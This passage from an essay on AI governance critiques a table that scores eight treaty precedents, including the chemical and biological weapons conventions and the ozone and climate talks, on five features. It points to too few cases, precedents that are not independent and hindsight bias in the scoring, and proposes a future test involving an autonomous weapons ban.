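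The table also has too few cases. It has eight precedents, but if each of the five features can be low, medium or high, there are 243 possible combinations. The eight are not independent either, since negotiators of the chemical treaty had studied the biological one and climate negotiators copied the ozone talks.

Hindsight also affects the scoring. Anyone who fills in the cost column knows the outcome, and may rate restraint as cheap because governments accepted it. In the 1970s the CFC industry predicted heavy losses, and a table made then might have given ozone the same cost rating as climate. Other features could fit the outcomes as well as these five, such as whether a technology confers prestige or whether the leading powers were on good terms.

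*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works, defends historical comparison on different grounds. A precedent can supply concepts or show that a proposal is thinkable, even if the technologies differ. Learning that a policy that worked elsewhere would fail for AI is also useful. By that standard, the biological convention is as instructive as the Montreal Protocol.

The fairest test of the five features is a case whose outcome is still unknown. The features suggest that the United States and Russia will not accept a binding ban on autonomous weapons by 2028. If both countries accept one, cost matters less than the older cases imply.
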